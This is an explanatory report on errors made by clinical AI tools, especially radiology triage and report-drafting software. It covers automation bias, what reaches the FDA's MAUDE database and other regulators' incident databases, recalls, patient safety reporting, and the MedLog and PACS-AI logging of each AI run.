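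One small experiment was roughly of that kind, though it didn't vary the style. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), three radiologists edited either a standard template or a draft written by GPT-4, a general language model. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the GPT-4 drafts, and the difference in clinically significant errors was not statistically significant. With only three readers, however, a worrying increase in these errors could easily have gone undetected.

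The evidence from daily practice is more substantial. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* reports that a model that drafts X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient at Northwestern University in Chicago. *GenAI boosts radiology reporting efficiency* describes how experienced radiologists then rated reports written with and without the model, not knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy and similar kinds of errors in both groups. This is good evidence that drafting did not make reports much worse overall, but because the raters judged finished reports, it can't show how many of the remaining errors began in a draft.

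The same problem limits a much larger comparison. In December 2026, trade publications reported that radiologists made fewer errors with First Read, a drafting system from Aidoc. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reproduces the figures from Aidoc's announcement of a "preliminary" study rather than from a journal article. Subspecialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases on a scale adapted from RADPEER, without knowing which reports had been drafted with First Read. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports with First Read and 4.4% without. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

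Aidoc makes First Read and would profit from its success. The FDA had not cleared it as of mid-2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Aidoc receives FDA breakthrough status for AI radiology report drafting*, and the later announcement still calls it investigational. The blinding is a strength because reviewers couldn't favour reports for involving AI. But the comparison is fair only if the two groups of scans were equally difficult and the radiologists equally skilled.

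Even a fair comparison of the totals would not show whether First Read caused new errors. The announced rates amount to 240 important discrepancies per 10,000 CT reports instead of 440. The drafts may have prevented 200 errors and caused none, or prevented 300 and caused 100. To find out, reviewers would need the original drafts and, ideally, readings the radiologists made before seeing them.

Mosaic Clinical Technologies, another company with a drafting product, used old reports that radiologists had written without AI, so automation bias could not have affected them. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* covers 237,905 examinations and claims that the models increased detection by about 40% on average. Expert panels reviewed a random subset of cases in which the draft, the report or both had flagged a finding, so they did not look for abnormalities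 that both had missed.

### Fewer errors in total, but some new ones

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reviews the best evidence that AI lowers total error. In MASAI, a Swedish trial, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and AI reduced reading work by 44.3%. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. When Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Similar results from three large programmes are stronger evidence about whether AI helps screening overall than a ten-reader laboratory experiment.

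Not every tool brings this benefit. Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham tested Aidoc's triage software for brain haemorrhage on nearly 10,000 head CTs. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports that it improved neither radiologists' diagnostic performance nor their turnaround times. In a study of five radiologists described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*, three read faster with AI and four felt more confident, but overall accuracy did not improve. Some also asked senior colleagues for help less often when they used certain systems. Unless the AI made those readings more accurate, they lost a human check without a replacement.

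A tool can reduce the total number of errors and still cause new ones. In the head CT example, radiologists who ignore the software miss 50 of the 1,000 bleeds. Suppose that radiologists who use it miss only 1% of the 900 bleeds it flags, but a third of the 100 it doesn't flag.

| Of 1,000 bleeds | Software has no effect on radiologists | Radiologists follow the software |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the bleed, radiologist misses it | 45 | 9 |
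| Both miss the bleed | 5 | 33 |
| Total missing from reports | 50 | 42 |
| Software's misses that radiologists correct | 95 | 67 |

The hospital would be right to keep this software, because it leaves eight fewer bleeds unreported. Radiologists now catch 36 bleeds they would have missed without a flag, but they also miss 28 they would have caught without the software, because it didn't flag them. If the hospital looks only at the total, it has no reason to look for the 28. It could prevent some of those misses and keep most of the benefit by finding out which bleeds the software tends to miss and warning its radiologists about them.

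In a study at Northwell Health, an American hospital network, researchers ran an Aidoc algorithm on 3,856 scans of the brain's arteries in silent mode, so radiologists didn't see its results. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that the algorithm found 55 aneurysms that were missing from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists found 30 that the algorithm had missed. Suppose the hospital switched the results on, and radiologists accepted all 55 correct marks but overlooked a third of the 30. They would find 45 more aneurysms in total, but ten patients who had been diagnosed in silent mode would now be missed, and neither the software nor the report would show their aneurysms.

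### Is the clinician's review enough?

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI results before anyone acts on them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that this makes doctors ultimately responsible for systems they cannot reliably check. It describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool rates it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's result may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification and reassuring the patient, and if the tool proves right, the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis. It is therefore often easier for doctors to follow the AI even when they think it is wrong.

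When Aidoc (2026) announced a regulatory step for First Read in June 2026, it listed automation bias among the known risks of AI that writes reports, and said that its design preserves clinician oversight and final approval. Another vendor, a2z, states that the physician "independently reviews the complete study" and remains responsible for the diagnosis. But a radiologist who has already read the draft is no longer fully independent of it, even if the product's terms require an independent review.

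Some evidence suggests that clinicians can catch AI errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI's first opinion with second readers who followed a human's. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a human. The second readers apparently did not defer to the AI, and they dismissed a few of its correct findings. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen threshold the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers did.

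These results are compatible with those of Chen's team if clinicians check what the AI shows them more carefully than what it leaves out. A false mark gives a radiologist a specific place to inspect, but when the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist can find it only by searching the images in full. False marks also misled readers in the experiments by Bernstein and Kim, which suggests that the difference is only a matter of degree. A hospital that relies on clinician review should still worry most about what the AI misses.

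Radiologists could keep their readings independent of the AI by recording one before its result appears, as participants in the radiography experiment did before answering again with the AI's feedback. Doing this on every scan would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, but doing it on a random sample would be practical and would show how often radiologists change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's result. It would not work for triage software that reorders the worklist, because radiologists can tell what the software found from a scan's place in the queue.

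## What regulators and safety organisations receive

A hospital that finds an AI misread can warn its own radiologists, but other hospitals may be running the same software. Those hospitals usually depend on warnings from the vendor, a regulator or a safety organisation, which can pass on only the cases they receive. In the United States, the FDA keeps the main public collection of such cases in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Each entry is a medical device report, or device report, which is separate from the radiologist's signed report.

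### Who has to tell the FDA

American hospitals have fewer reporting duties than manufacturers. According to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* page, hospitals must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but a serious injury only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. Hospitals don't have to report malfunctions, but the FDA invites them to on its *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* page. The deadlines below come from LegalFix's *§ 803.10*, a copy of the federal regulation, and from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

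| Who reports | What happened | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Death that may be related to a device | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Serious injury related to a device | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Hospital | Malfunction without death or serious injury | FDA, if the hospital chooses to report | None |
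| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days if the public needs urgent protection |

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. This test works better for a pump that stops pumping than for software that is sometimes wrong.

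Suppose triage software fails to flag a bleed on a head CT, but the radiologist finds it. The patient is unharmed, so the hospital has no duty to tell the FDA or the manufacturer. If the manufacturer hears about the case anyway, it has to decide whether the miss was a malfunction and whether a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm. It could argue that the answer to both is no. Software that finds 90% of bleeds will miss the other 10% even when it works as designed, so one miss doesn't show a malfunction. And if the instructions require radiologists to read every scan, flagged or not, a radiologist should catch the bleed if the software misses one again.

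That last step is doubtful, because radiologists may miss more when they can see that the AI found nothing, as they did in Yan Chen's mammography experiment. A manufacturer that assumes the radiologist will catch the error may therefore underestimate the danger of it happening again.

If a patient comes to serious harm, the duty to report still applies when the clinician made a mistake. The regulation lists user error among the factors that can make an event reportable, according to Babic and colleagues. So if a radiologist dismissed a real bleed because the software showed no flag, and the patient suffered lasting damage, the hospital should tell the manufacturer. But someone there first has to suspect that the software contributed. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a systematic review, lists reasons for poor reporting, including failure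 to connect an event with a device, staff not knowing how to report, and a culture of not reporting.

Predictive scores fit the reporting rules even less well. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that the patient turns out not to have. The device allowed a 20% chance of no disease, so this case alone can't be called a malfunction. If the device gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 had the disease, it would clearly be wrong. But that error is visible only across the group, and hospitals and manufacturers file device reports about individual events.

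### What the device reports contain

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 device reports from 2010 to 2023. Two kinds of product, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports. Only two reports had the product code QAS, which the FDA uses for software that triages scans. At the error rates in the earlier example of 1,000 head CTs, such software would make two errors in fewer than 40 scans.

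The two products that dominate the reports are not necessarily the worst. Their makers may be more conscientious about reporting, as the researchers point out, and MAUDE doesn't record how often hospitals or patients use a device. Ten reports would be reassuring for a tool that has read ten million scans, but not for one that has read a thousand.

None of the 943 entries gave the location of the event, 32% had no date, and 30% did not give the reporter's occupation. Dates and occupations were missing more often than in device reports generally. The paper reports that 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, but its counts (610 of 943) give 65%. Without a location, nobody can use MAUDE to find out whether several hospitals have had trouble with the same type of scanner or patient.

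A complete form may still leave the AI's role unclear. Two of the 943 reports recorded the death of a glucose meter user. In one, the caller later explained that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing suggested a connection. A third case looks much more like an AI misread. In January 2019, a patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow in the heart's arteries. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and doctors discovered that the analysis had given a false negative. HeartFlow reported an injury but concluded that one of its analysts, rather than its software, had made the mistake. HeartFlow may well be right, but the public has only the company's account.

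A product with few reports can still be dangerous. MAUDE held only two reports about the WAVE Clinical Platform, which lets staff monitor patients remotely. In both, the system had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

The largest analysis so far, *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,852 reports on the 1,247 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2025. Li, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to classify the 1,841 reports that contained text. The analysis includes nearly twice as many reports as the earlier study, but it also covers more devices and later years, so the increase doesn't show that AI had become less safe.

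The model disagreed with the manufacturer's choice of death, injury or malfunction in 119 reports, or about 6%. Human reviewers checked a sample of these disagreements, called about half of them ties and mostly sided with the model on the rest. The manufacturers' categories therefore seem to match their descriptions fairly well. The bigger problem is that the descriptions can be too short for a person or a model to work out what the software showed and what the clinician did next. They averaged about 120 words, and the shortest had four.

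Many of the problems in MAUDE also have little to do with AI results. In the model's classification, wrong or imprecise readings were the most common problem, but defective components came second, largely because of faulty ultrasound probes. In one case, a 78-year-old woman with a suspected stroke vomited and stopped breathing during an MRI scan, and staff could not revive her. According to the device report, the head coil and the position of the surveillance camera had prevented staff from noticing her distress. The manufacturer had classified the event as an injury, but the model labelled it a death, and the reviewers agreed. The published account describes no wrong AI result, and the case is in the data because the scanner is on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

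That list also leaves out software that the FDA has never authorised as a device, which can include risk scores that a hospital or record vendor builds into the health record. If a sepsis alert isn't on the list, its errors won't appear in these studies, even if they harm patients.

### Why a low count is hard to read

Hospitals file a very small share of medical device reports. *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts their share of the US database MAUDE at about 0.5%, with another 0.7% from people who report voluntarily. In Israel, medical institutions contributed between 3.3% and 8.6%. These figures cover all devices, but the small US share matters especially for AI, because a manufacturer can detect a crash on its own server but often needs a hospital to tell it that a plausible result was wrong.

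Most of the software's errors can go unreported, as an invented example shows. In the earlier case of 50 hospitals, the software missed 2,000 bleeds a year. Radiologists corrected 1,500 of these, which the hospitals have no duty to report, and the other 500 ended in wrong signed reports. Suppose that 50 of those 500 patients suffer serious injury, that the hospitals recognise half of these injuries as harm, and that staff check what the software showed in one out of five recognised cases. The manufacturer would then learn of five cases a year. If staff checked the software's output in every recognised case, the manufacturer would learn of 25, although the software had not changed.

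One device report can also cover more than one event, because a scheme lets manufacturers of eligible devices submit certain malfunctions as grouped summaries. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 552 of 903 AI devices were eligible.

MAUDE can still show that a particular kind of failure has happened at least once, which may be reason enough for a hospital to test its own copy of the software. It can't give an error rate, and a device with no reports may be safe, rarely used or poorly monitored.

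### Recalls

A recall may remove a product from use or correct it in place, which for software often means an update. Ren and colleagues studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by August 2024, typically about 15 months after authorisation. They searched for earlier signs of trouble in MAUDE and in safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries, and found none for 22 of the 43 recalled devices.

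A hospital that had checked only these public databases would have found no sign of a problem with about half of the devices that manufacturers later recalled. This doesn't prove that 22 warnings went missing. Manufacturers sometimes find faults through their own tests, and the researchers matched records by product and company names, which vary between countries, so they may have missed some reports.

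Devices that appeared in the databases were recalled more often. Manufacturers had recalled 14 of the 52 devices with entries in MAUDE, compared with 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither database. The study counted any entry up to the cutoff date, so some entries may have followed the recall, and the gap may overstate how well MAUDE predicts recalls.

Most recalls involved equipment with AI inside it, such as scanners, rather than stand-alone programs. Manufacturers recalled 29 of 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of 664 stand-alone programs (2.1%). The programs may be safer, or their faults may be harder to notice, because a broken probe stops work but a program that misses a bleed gives the same result as it would for a normal scan.

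Evidence from before authorisation may matter too. Recalls affected 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, but adjusting for other differences between devices made the link much less certain.

A separate study in *JAMA Health Forum* found more recalls. MedTech Dive reports that it covered 950 devices authorised up to November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The number of recalled AI devices ought to be the easiest figure to establish, but the two counts differ (43 and 60), probably because of different ways of matching recalls to devices at least as much as the slightly different dates.

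### Reporting in Britain and the European Union

In Britain, clinicians and patients can report suspected problems with devices, including software, through the Yellow Card scheme, which is run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A radiologist could report a misread that harmed nobody, but reporting is generally voluntary for clinicians, so the radiologist would have to decide that it was worth the time. Under rules in force in Great Britain since 16 June 2025, manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and normally have 15 days to report a serious incident.

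The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, also puts the main duty to report on manufacturers. They must report a serious incident to the national regulator within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died or their health unexpectedly and seriously declined, and within two days if there is a serious threat to public health. The EU's definition covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, even indirectly, so a bleed that the program missed but a radiologist caught could qualify. As in the United States, the manufacturer can still argue that a program with a known miss rate has not malfunctioned when it misses one bleed.

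In the EU, manufacturers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between a device's benefits and risks. A rise in misses from 10% to 20% might therefore be reportable even if no single miss was. But manufacturers can calculate a trend only from the cases they know about, which exclude misreads that hospitals correct without telling them.

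The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has its own duty to report incidents. For medical devices, that duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a missed bleed still falls under the medical device rules.

Europe's public databases give outsiders less information than MAUDE does. Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025. Most did not label devices as AI. Britain's public register did not disclose device names, and a separate government website listed safety alerts and notices. Each EU country kept its own safety records because the incident-reporting part of EUDAMED, the EU's shared device database, was not yet running. To find every incident involving one head CT tool, a researcher would have to search country by country, sometimes under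 different product names.

Ong and colleagues searched databases in the EU, Australia and the United States for entries about AI devices. They had to adapt their search to each database and screen many entries by hand, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace this work. They compare the result to driving in thick fog, where they could see enough to avoid a truck but not smaller objects. One member of the group worked for the MHRA, so the criticism comes partly from inside a regulator.

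### Patient safety organisations

American hospitals have another reason to keep AI errors to themselves, since a written analysis of what went wrong could help a patient's lawyer. To address this, Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organisations. These federally listed bodies collect and study safety events from many hospitals. An analysis that a hospital prepares for one of them under the act's rules is generally privileged, so a patient's lawyer can't demand it or use it in court.

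The privilege doesn't cover the medical record itself, and a hospital can't meet its duties to the FDA by sending the case to a patient safety organisation instead. If a patient dies after an AI misread, the hospital may need to report the death to both.

The protection that encourages hospitals to report also restricts what others can learn. A patient safety organisation can publish patterns after removing identifying details, but it can't freely pass one hospital's analysis to another. If the details removed include the scanner, the patient's age and the software version, other hospitals can't check whether they have the same problem. The law does allow disclosures to the FDA and to manufacturers about the safety of FDA-regulated products, so a hospital can tell the vendor about a software fault without losing its protection, though lawyers may still advise caution.

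In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, but hospitals don't have to follow it to be accredited.

### ECRI's network and survey

ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices and studies safety problems, announced in August 2026 that it had added a specific route for AI errors to its Problem Reporting Network. The network dates from 1972 and is free to use. ECRI's staff investigate each submission, tell the sender what they found, and issue hazard reports if manufacturers, hospitals or regulators need to know. ECRI also runs a federally certified patient safety organisation that has collected more than 8 million safety reports. ECRI describes the network as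 confidential, but confidentiality is not the same as legal privilege, so a hospital worried about lawsuits would have to choose carefully which route to use.

The network asks for errors that reached patients and also for those that clinicians caught first, such as a false alarm that a radiologist rejects or a bleed that the AI misses but a radiologist finds. Hospitals don't have to report either of these examples to the FDA. The network may not receive many reports, though, because reporting is voluntary and staff who don't fill in their own hospital's incident form are unlikely to fill in ECRI's.

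ECRI published a survey of 124 people with the announcement. In the survey, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not, and 35% were unsure. In answer to another question, 9%, or about 11 people, said they knew of an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

Most respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. A hospital would normally send its incident reports to them, but few of them would watch an AI tool read a scan. The AI tools they encountered most often were ambient scribes, which draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients (37%), so the answers are weak evidence about radiology. The 31% is also not an error rate, because a respondent who saw one wrong sentence in a year counts the same as one who saw a wrong result every day.

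The survey is more useful as a measure of what safety leaders know. Any AI tool in regular use will sometimes be wrong. If a hospital runs one on thousands of scans a year and its safety leader has heard of no wrong results, the leader has probably not been told about them. Many of the 34% who answered no may therefore be in much the same position as the 35% who were unsure. ECRI could help such a hospital investigate a suspicious case, but only if someone there could say which software version had run and what it had shown.

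## What to record each time the AI runs

A hospital can answer those questions if its systems create a record every time the AI runs, then add the clinician's actions and the patient's outcome as they become known. This event log has to cover ordinary runs as well as suspicious ones, because nobody knows at the time which results will turn out to be wrong.

Hospitals already log many events, such as when someone opens a chart in the electronic health record. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) points out that these time-stamped audit logs leave out the use of AI models. It proposes MedLog, a common log format for all medical AI. MedLog is modelled on syslog, the protocol computer systems use to send event messages to a central server.

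### MedLog's nine fields

One MedLog record covers one run of one model. The header contains an ID number for the run and the times when the software fetched its data and started. The model field holds the AI's name and version. The user field names who or what started the run, which for triage software is usually an automatic routing rule rather than a person. The target field identifies the patient. The inputs field holds the data the model received. A CT scan is too large to copy into a log, so the record stores a pointer to the images in the archive.

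Inputs belong in the log because they can change while the model stays the same. In March 2023, Clalit Health Services in Israel switched to a new kit for measuring an enzyme in the blood, which gradually shifted the values going into its model for predicting hospital admissions. Clalit was monitoring the model's inputs, so its staff noticed the shift and traced it to the kit.

The remaining four fields describe what the run produced and what happened afterward. The optional artifacts field holds by-products of the calculation, such as a confidence score or a map of the image areas that influenced the result. The outputs field holds what people could see. Outcomes cover what clinicians did and what happened to the patient, and feedback holds any rating or comment from users.

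The system sends the first five fields to the log as soon as the run starts. Later messages carry the same identifying number and fill in the rest. An outcome may arrive months afterwards and may be only loosely linked to the AI's result, so MedLog allows a note on how strong the link is. A surgeon's finding at the spot the software marked would be stronger evidence than a diagnosis code from another hospital.

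### Runs that fail

The first message goes out before the model has produced anything, so a run that crashes still leaves a record. Without that record, staff could mistake the scan for a normal one, and the software would look better than it is. Suppose 100 patients have a bleed, the software fails on 20 of their scans, and it flags 72 of the other 80. Its detection rate would be 90% if the failed runs were left out, but 72% across all the patients with a bleed.

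AI jobs can fail often. In *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026) describe a free platform that runs imaging AI on a hospital's own computers, which they have installed at six Canadian sites. Over about seven weeks in the summer of 2026, PACS-AI at the Montreal Heart Institute sent 607 jobs to its models for coronary angiograms (X-ray films of the heart's arteries). Of these, 92 (15.2%) failed, all because the exam contained no images of the kind the model needed.

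Those failures probably did patients no harm, but staff can tell this only because PACS-AI records the reason for each one. It distinguishes deliberate skips, such as when the model doesn't support the view, from crashes caused by missing image data or a lack of memory.

MedLog opens its record when the model starts, so a scan that never reaches the AI server leaves no record. A hospital that wants to catch these cases should open the record when the scanner finishes the examination, and add the reason if no model runs. The entry could have been "not analysed: patient under 18" for the child in the Royal College of Radiologists' story, whose head CT the triage software did not prioritise.

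### Details that help to find a misread

MedLog has to suit chatbots and billing software as well as radiology, so it leaves many details to the hospital. Most of the extra information a radiology department needs will fit in MedLog's nine fields.

The log should keep the result exactly as the radiologist first saw it, since running the software again may give a different one. The model's version number may not be enough to explain the difference. Kadoury and colleagues found that the same model could give inconsistent results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library that runs it. They now send ten test examinations with each model so that a hospital can check that its copy reproduces the expected results. The log should therefore include the version of the whole software package, along with the scanner's make, model and software version.

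The record also needs the threshold. Triage software typically calculates a score for each scan and flags those above the threshold. If someone raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, a scan that scores 0.45 will no longer be flagged, even though the model hasn't changed.

The log should also record when the clinician opened the result. A wrong result that nobody opened is still an AI misread, but it can't have caused an error. The Montreal models processed 413 angiogram studies in those seven weeks, or about 260 a month. Clinicians consulted a result in only about 110 procedures a month, even after six months of growing use, so they probably left more than half of the results unopened. Triage software has no result to open, so its log should record when the flag appeared on the worklist and when the radiologist opened the scan.

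If the radiologist recorded a reading before seeing the AI's result, the log should include it. A department could ask for such readings on a random sample of scans.

When an AI tool drafts notes or reports, the hospital should keep the drafts as well as the final versions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which patients' follow-up care has gaps and clinicians had used an AI tool to draft many of the visit notes. If the clinic had kept only the final notes, nobody could tell whether the tool left out the follow-up or the clinician deleted it. In radiology, the log should include the draft, the signed report, and the report's number, which links any later addendum to the AI run.

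### A complete record of a missed bleed

A complete record for the earlier case, in which a radiologist saw no flag and mistook a small bleed for an artefact, might look like this (the details are invented).

| Field | Entry | When added |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Run 48213. Scan finished 02:10, images received 02:13, run started 02:14. Status: completed | During the run |
| Model | Head CT triage, version 3.2.1, package 7. Flag threshold 0.50 | During the run |
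| User | Automatic routing rule for adult head CTs | During the run |
| Target | Patient code 90344, age 71, examination 7715 | During the run |
| Inputs | Pointer to series 3, slices 5 mm thick. Scanner B, software version 8.4 | During the run |
| Artifacts | Score 0.38, highest in the left frontal area | During the run |
| Outputs | No flag. Worklist showed "analysed, nothing suspected" from 02:15 | During the run |
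| Outcomes (clinician) | No reading before the AI result and no AI draft. Radiologist R17 opened the scan at 02:41 and signed report 7715 at 02:52: "No intracranial haemorrhage" | Same night |
| Outcomes (patient) | Second CT shows a left frontal bleed; addendum to report 7715 | Day 7 |
| Outcomes (adjudication) | Two neuroradiologists, unaware of the AI result, agree that the bleed was visible on the first scan. AI misread: missed bleed | Day 20 |
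| Feedback | No rating on the night. Radiologist recalls a bright area and says the missing flag made an artefact seem more likely | Day 8 |

With this record, the hospital knows that the software missed the bleed because the scan scored 0.38, below the 0.50 needed for a flag. If other missed bleeds have similar scores, a lower threshold would catch some of them but also raise more false flags. If most of them score close to zero, the model can't detect that kind of bleed, and no practical threshold will help.

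The record doesn't prove that the missing flag caused the wrong report. The radiologist gave that explanation after learning of the mistake, and might have dismissed the bright area anyway.

### Four pilots

Noori and colleagues tried MedLog on four AI systems that hospitals were already running or testing.

| Place | What the AI does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Warns of organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
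| Ho Chi Minh City | Warns that tetanus is getting worse | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracts data from charts for sepsis quality reports | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

None of these systems reads scans, and MedLog's designers also ran the pilots. The pilots did not test whether logging reduces harm, but they are useful evidence about whether a log can reveal faults that staff and developers have missed. The best example comes from Bern.

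The system there, BEACON, recalculates each patient's risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after patients arrived. They were right, since 16.5% of all alarms in the log fell in the first hour after admission. Based on the number of records, patients were monitored for about 88 hours each on average, so the first hour was only slightly more than 1% of the monitored time. The early alarms also did little to identify patients in danger, because they were about as frequent among patients who stayed stable as among those whose organs later failed. The hospital stopped sending alarms during the first hour, when doctors are already watching a new patient closely.

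The second fault was more dangerous, and nobody at the bedside had reported it. BEACON uses blood tests for lactate, which rises when the circulation is failing. For patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the predicted risk should have been high. Noori and colleagues found that it averaged 0.18 if the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but only 0.01 if the test was more than 22 hours old.

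This is probably because doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient. In the training data, a long gap since the last test was a sign that the patient was doing well, so the model learned to lower its risk estimate. But a patient can also deteriorate without anyone ordering a test, which is when a warning would help most.

Staff in the room can notice too many alarms, but they had no similar way to notice this fault, because a falling score looks like recovery and doesn't set off an alarm. If the patient then collapsed, it would look like a sudden decline that nobody could have predicted. A doctor who became worried would probably order a lactate test, which would update the data and remove the problem for that patient. The pattern is visible only to someone who compares many patients and knows the score at each moment, the age of the last test and what happened afterwards.

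BEACON's developers had expected something like this and tested for it, but found only a small effect. Their test excluded the times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which was when the fault was worst.

The fall from 0.18 to 0.01 may overstate the model's error a little. Patients who go a day without a lactate test often look well, and some may have been at low risk until shortly before they deteriorated. The analysis also covers only 72 patients, so the figure for the longest gaps could depend on a few of them. Even so, predicting an average risk of 1% for patients hours from circulatory failure is a serious error for a warning system.

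The hospital could find this fault because it logged every prediction, including those that set off no alarm. The tetanus pilot in Vietnam created a record only when the predicted probability passed 50%. That log could show that alerts stayed frequent while patients were recovering, a stage the training data had barely covered, but not how often the model gave a low score to a patient who was getting worse. A radiology department that logs only flagged scans would likewise have no log entry for any bleed the software missed.

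The two American pilots show other limits of logs. In San Diego, a language model answered the same questions about each chart several times, and its answers agreed with one another 95.4% of the time on average. That measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the model could repeat the same wrong answer. In New York, a model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. The error had almost no effect on the overall figures because evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records. The researchers found it by analysing times of day separately.

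### Feedback buttons

PACS-AI logs each run's inputs, outputs, times and model version, along with what the clinician did. It also asks clinicians to rate the results. They can agree or disagree, correct the label, report poor image quality or say what they did next. Anyone who gives a negative rating has to choose a reason from a fixed list, which makes the answers easier to count than free text.

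Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians gave 638 ratings, of which 498 were positive. The 140 negative ratings had these reasons:

| Reason | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 |
| Disagreement about a measurement | 33 |
| Unclear or wordy text | 24 |
| Wrong series or wrong side of the body | 19 |
| Too slow | 14 |
| Other | 9 |

Only some of these are possible AI misreads, because a slow result or a wordy sentence may still be correct. The published list also has no separate reason for false alarms, which are among the errors a hospital most needs to count.

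The ratings covered 14.9% of the reports the software produced, which implies about 4,300 reports in total. Clinicians would have been unhappy with about 3% of all reports if every unrated one was satisfactory, or 22% if the unrated reports were like the rated ones. Kadoury and colleagues warn that clinicians look at flagged cases and disagreements more often than at others, so the approval rate is a biased measure of accuracy.

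A clinician's rating can also be wrong. In the tetanus pilot, a doctor dismissed or was unsure about five alerts for one patient, all of which came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. The log made it possible to compare the alerts with what happened later, which showed that they were good warnings.

PACS-AI collects more useful feedback when clinicians correct an outline the software has drawn. It stores the correction with the model version, so a reviewer can see where the two outlines differ. For example, if the software wrongly included a blood vessel in a nodule measurement, the correction would show this, but a click on "disagree" would not. This too depends on clinicians making the correction, so buttons and corrections are best treated as extra evidence about some cases, alongside the automatic log, which covers all of them.

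### Objections to keeping a log

Hospital lawyers may worry that a log will help patients sue. If a radiologist dismissed a correct flag, the log will contain the flag, the time and the radiologist's code. Noori and colleagues suggest storing the AI's results in the health record and only pointers to them in the log, which would keep the log separate from the legal medical record. A court might still demand the log, and in the United States, the privilege for work with patient safety organisations may not cover a log that the hospital keeps for its daily operations.

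But the hospital still faces this risk if it keeps no log. The health record's audit log may already show when the radiologist opened the chart, and the vendor may have its own copy of the AI's result. The hospital would then have to defend its radiologist with less evidence than the vendor has. A log can also help the radiologist by proving that the software gave a wrong result. The more serious drawback is defensive medicine, and the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues found slight signs of it.

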